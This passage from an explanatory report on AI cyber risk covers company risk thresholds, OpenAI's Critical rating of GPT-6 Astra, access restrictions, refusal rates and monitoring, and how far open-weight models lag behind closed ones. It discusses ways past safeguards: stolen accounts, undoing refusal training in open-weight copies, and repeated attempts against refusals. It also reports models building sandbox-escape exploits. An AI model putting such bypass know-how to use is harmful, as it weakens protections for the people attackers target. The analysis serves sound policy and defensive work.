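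Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts more weight on help to attackers. Its February 2025 version included a threshold for models that assist with high-impact attacks enough to cut the overall cost by a factor of ten or more. In the invented intrusion, using the model for work inside the network cuts the total cost only by a factor of three. In September 2025 Google replaced this threshold with a broader test of whether the help is enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is closer to what matters than cost, but it is harder to measure because it also depends on how many attackers use the model and what they attack.

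The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set no formal threshold for cyber operations, but listed them as a capability to investigate and mentioned different levels of access as a possible response.

Each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. In the report on its uplift trial, RAND recommends that regulators require developers to report how much their models could help attackers, which would give outsiders a figure that the thresholds don't provide.

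### The evidence for rating GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and later placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It paused whatever internal work with Astra did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

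Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, the test of exploits for Chrome. Astra scored 100%, but these flaws were already public, and OpenAI was concerned that the model had encountered them in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. On that test, Astra managed to run its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

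OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found new flaws in both and combined them into working exploits. The browser exploit escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer, which the browser flaw in Irregular's evaluation could not have done alone. The operating system exploit turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

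This is strong evidence that Astra can develop serious exploits for well-protected software, but weaker evidence that it meets the threshold as worded. The post describes one browser and one operating system in detail, while the first condition requires "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity level. OpenAI doesn't state which condition Astra met. Its summary of the finding resembles the first condition but makes a weaker claim, since it refers to work without "a person guiding each step" and adds that the model needs the right tools and access.

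Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored lower, at 42.4%, on ExploitGym, another test of exploit development. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so it is harder to consider the second condition proven on the evidence from September.

AISI's later results on Zero Energy, a simulated network, strengthened the case. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report from cursdeguvernare.ro, says the models' independent research and tool-building on that network support OpenAI's assessment. The test is closer to the second condition than any exploit benchmark is, because the models received only a goal and had to work out how to reach it. But it covered only one network, which the models attacked from the inside.

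No prominent outside expert seems to have rejected the designation itself. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the designation raised questions about how to release such a model safely. OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and released the model on 3 September.

OpenAI has commercial reasons both to want a Critical rating and to avoid one. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue, and a Critical rating advertises the model's skill to those customers. The rating also delayed the release and restricted what OpenAI could offer. Neither interest shows that the rating is wrong, but outsiders would have more reason to trust it if they could repeat the browser and operating system tests.

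### Who gets access

A model's cyber skills help attackers only if they can access them. OpenAI initially gave a small group of testers full access to Astra's advanced cyber functions, and planned to extend that access to defenders through its Daybreak programme. According to Android Central, the general version could review code for security problems at launch but could not create exploits. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also restricts access, with three levels for its most capable models.

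Such restrictions depend on knowing who the customer is. An attacker could get the same access by stealing an approved researcher's account, and approved researchers could misuse their own access. OpenAI therefore also relies on automatic classifiers and on monitoring, which covers multiple conversations for high-risk users. Accounts it considers risky get more refusals. The company admits these checks may also block legitimate work, including defensive work.

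Refusals make misuse harder, but a refusal rate doesn't directly measure protection. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and let 8.5% through. If an attacker's attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 59% chance of at least one success. With GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate of 59%, the chance would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and several suspicious requests may get an account blocked. An intrusion also needs many answers, so one success is rarely enough. Refusals protect less against phishing, since the request may look legitimate.

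These barriers work only while the developer runs the model. AISI explained in July 2026 that they don't carry over to open-weight models, because nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer, ban its user or withdraw it after a problem appears. Before release, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

Safeguards hardly hindered the open-weight models in AISI's tests. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's safeguards also did not block exploit development or other offensive work when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model. A closed model's refusals and restrictions don't matter to an attacker who can carry out the attack with an open-weight model.

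### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that an open-weight model matches and comparing their release dates. In July 2026 it put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The table shows the basis for that estimate and the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones. An attempt of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

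| Open-weight model | Single tasks | The Last Ones | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Matches Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Matches Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Matches Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

The range of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 but is too short for DeepSeek V4-Pro on long attacks. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been a leading model in cybersecurity. V4-Pro's low price partly makes up for this, since an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the cost of one with Opus, but more attempts won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

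AISI also warned that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, they would match it between August and November. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but was still significantly below the newest leading models. Kimi K3 appeared only three months after Mythos Preview, so this finding doesn't contradict the estimated lag.

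If the same lag holds for GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. With the older lag of 6 to 10 months, it would appear between March and July. The NCSC's forecast, as reported by Help Net Security, covers all of 2027, so it allows for a much longer delay than the lag alone implies. This is sensible because the lag estimate comes from a few models and may not hold after a large jump.

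AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. The furniture maker benefits only if its software suppliers use that time to release patches and it installs them.
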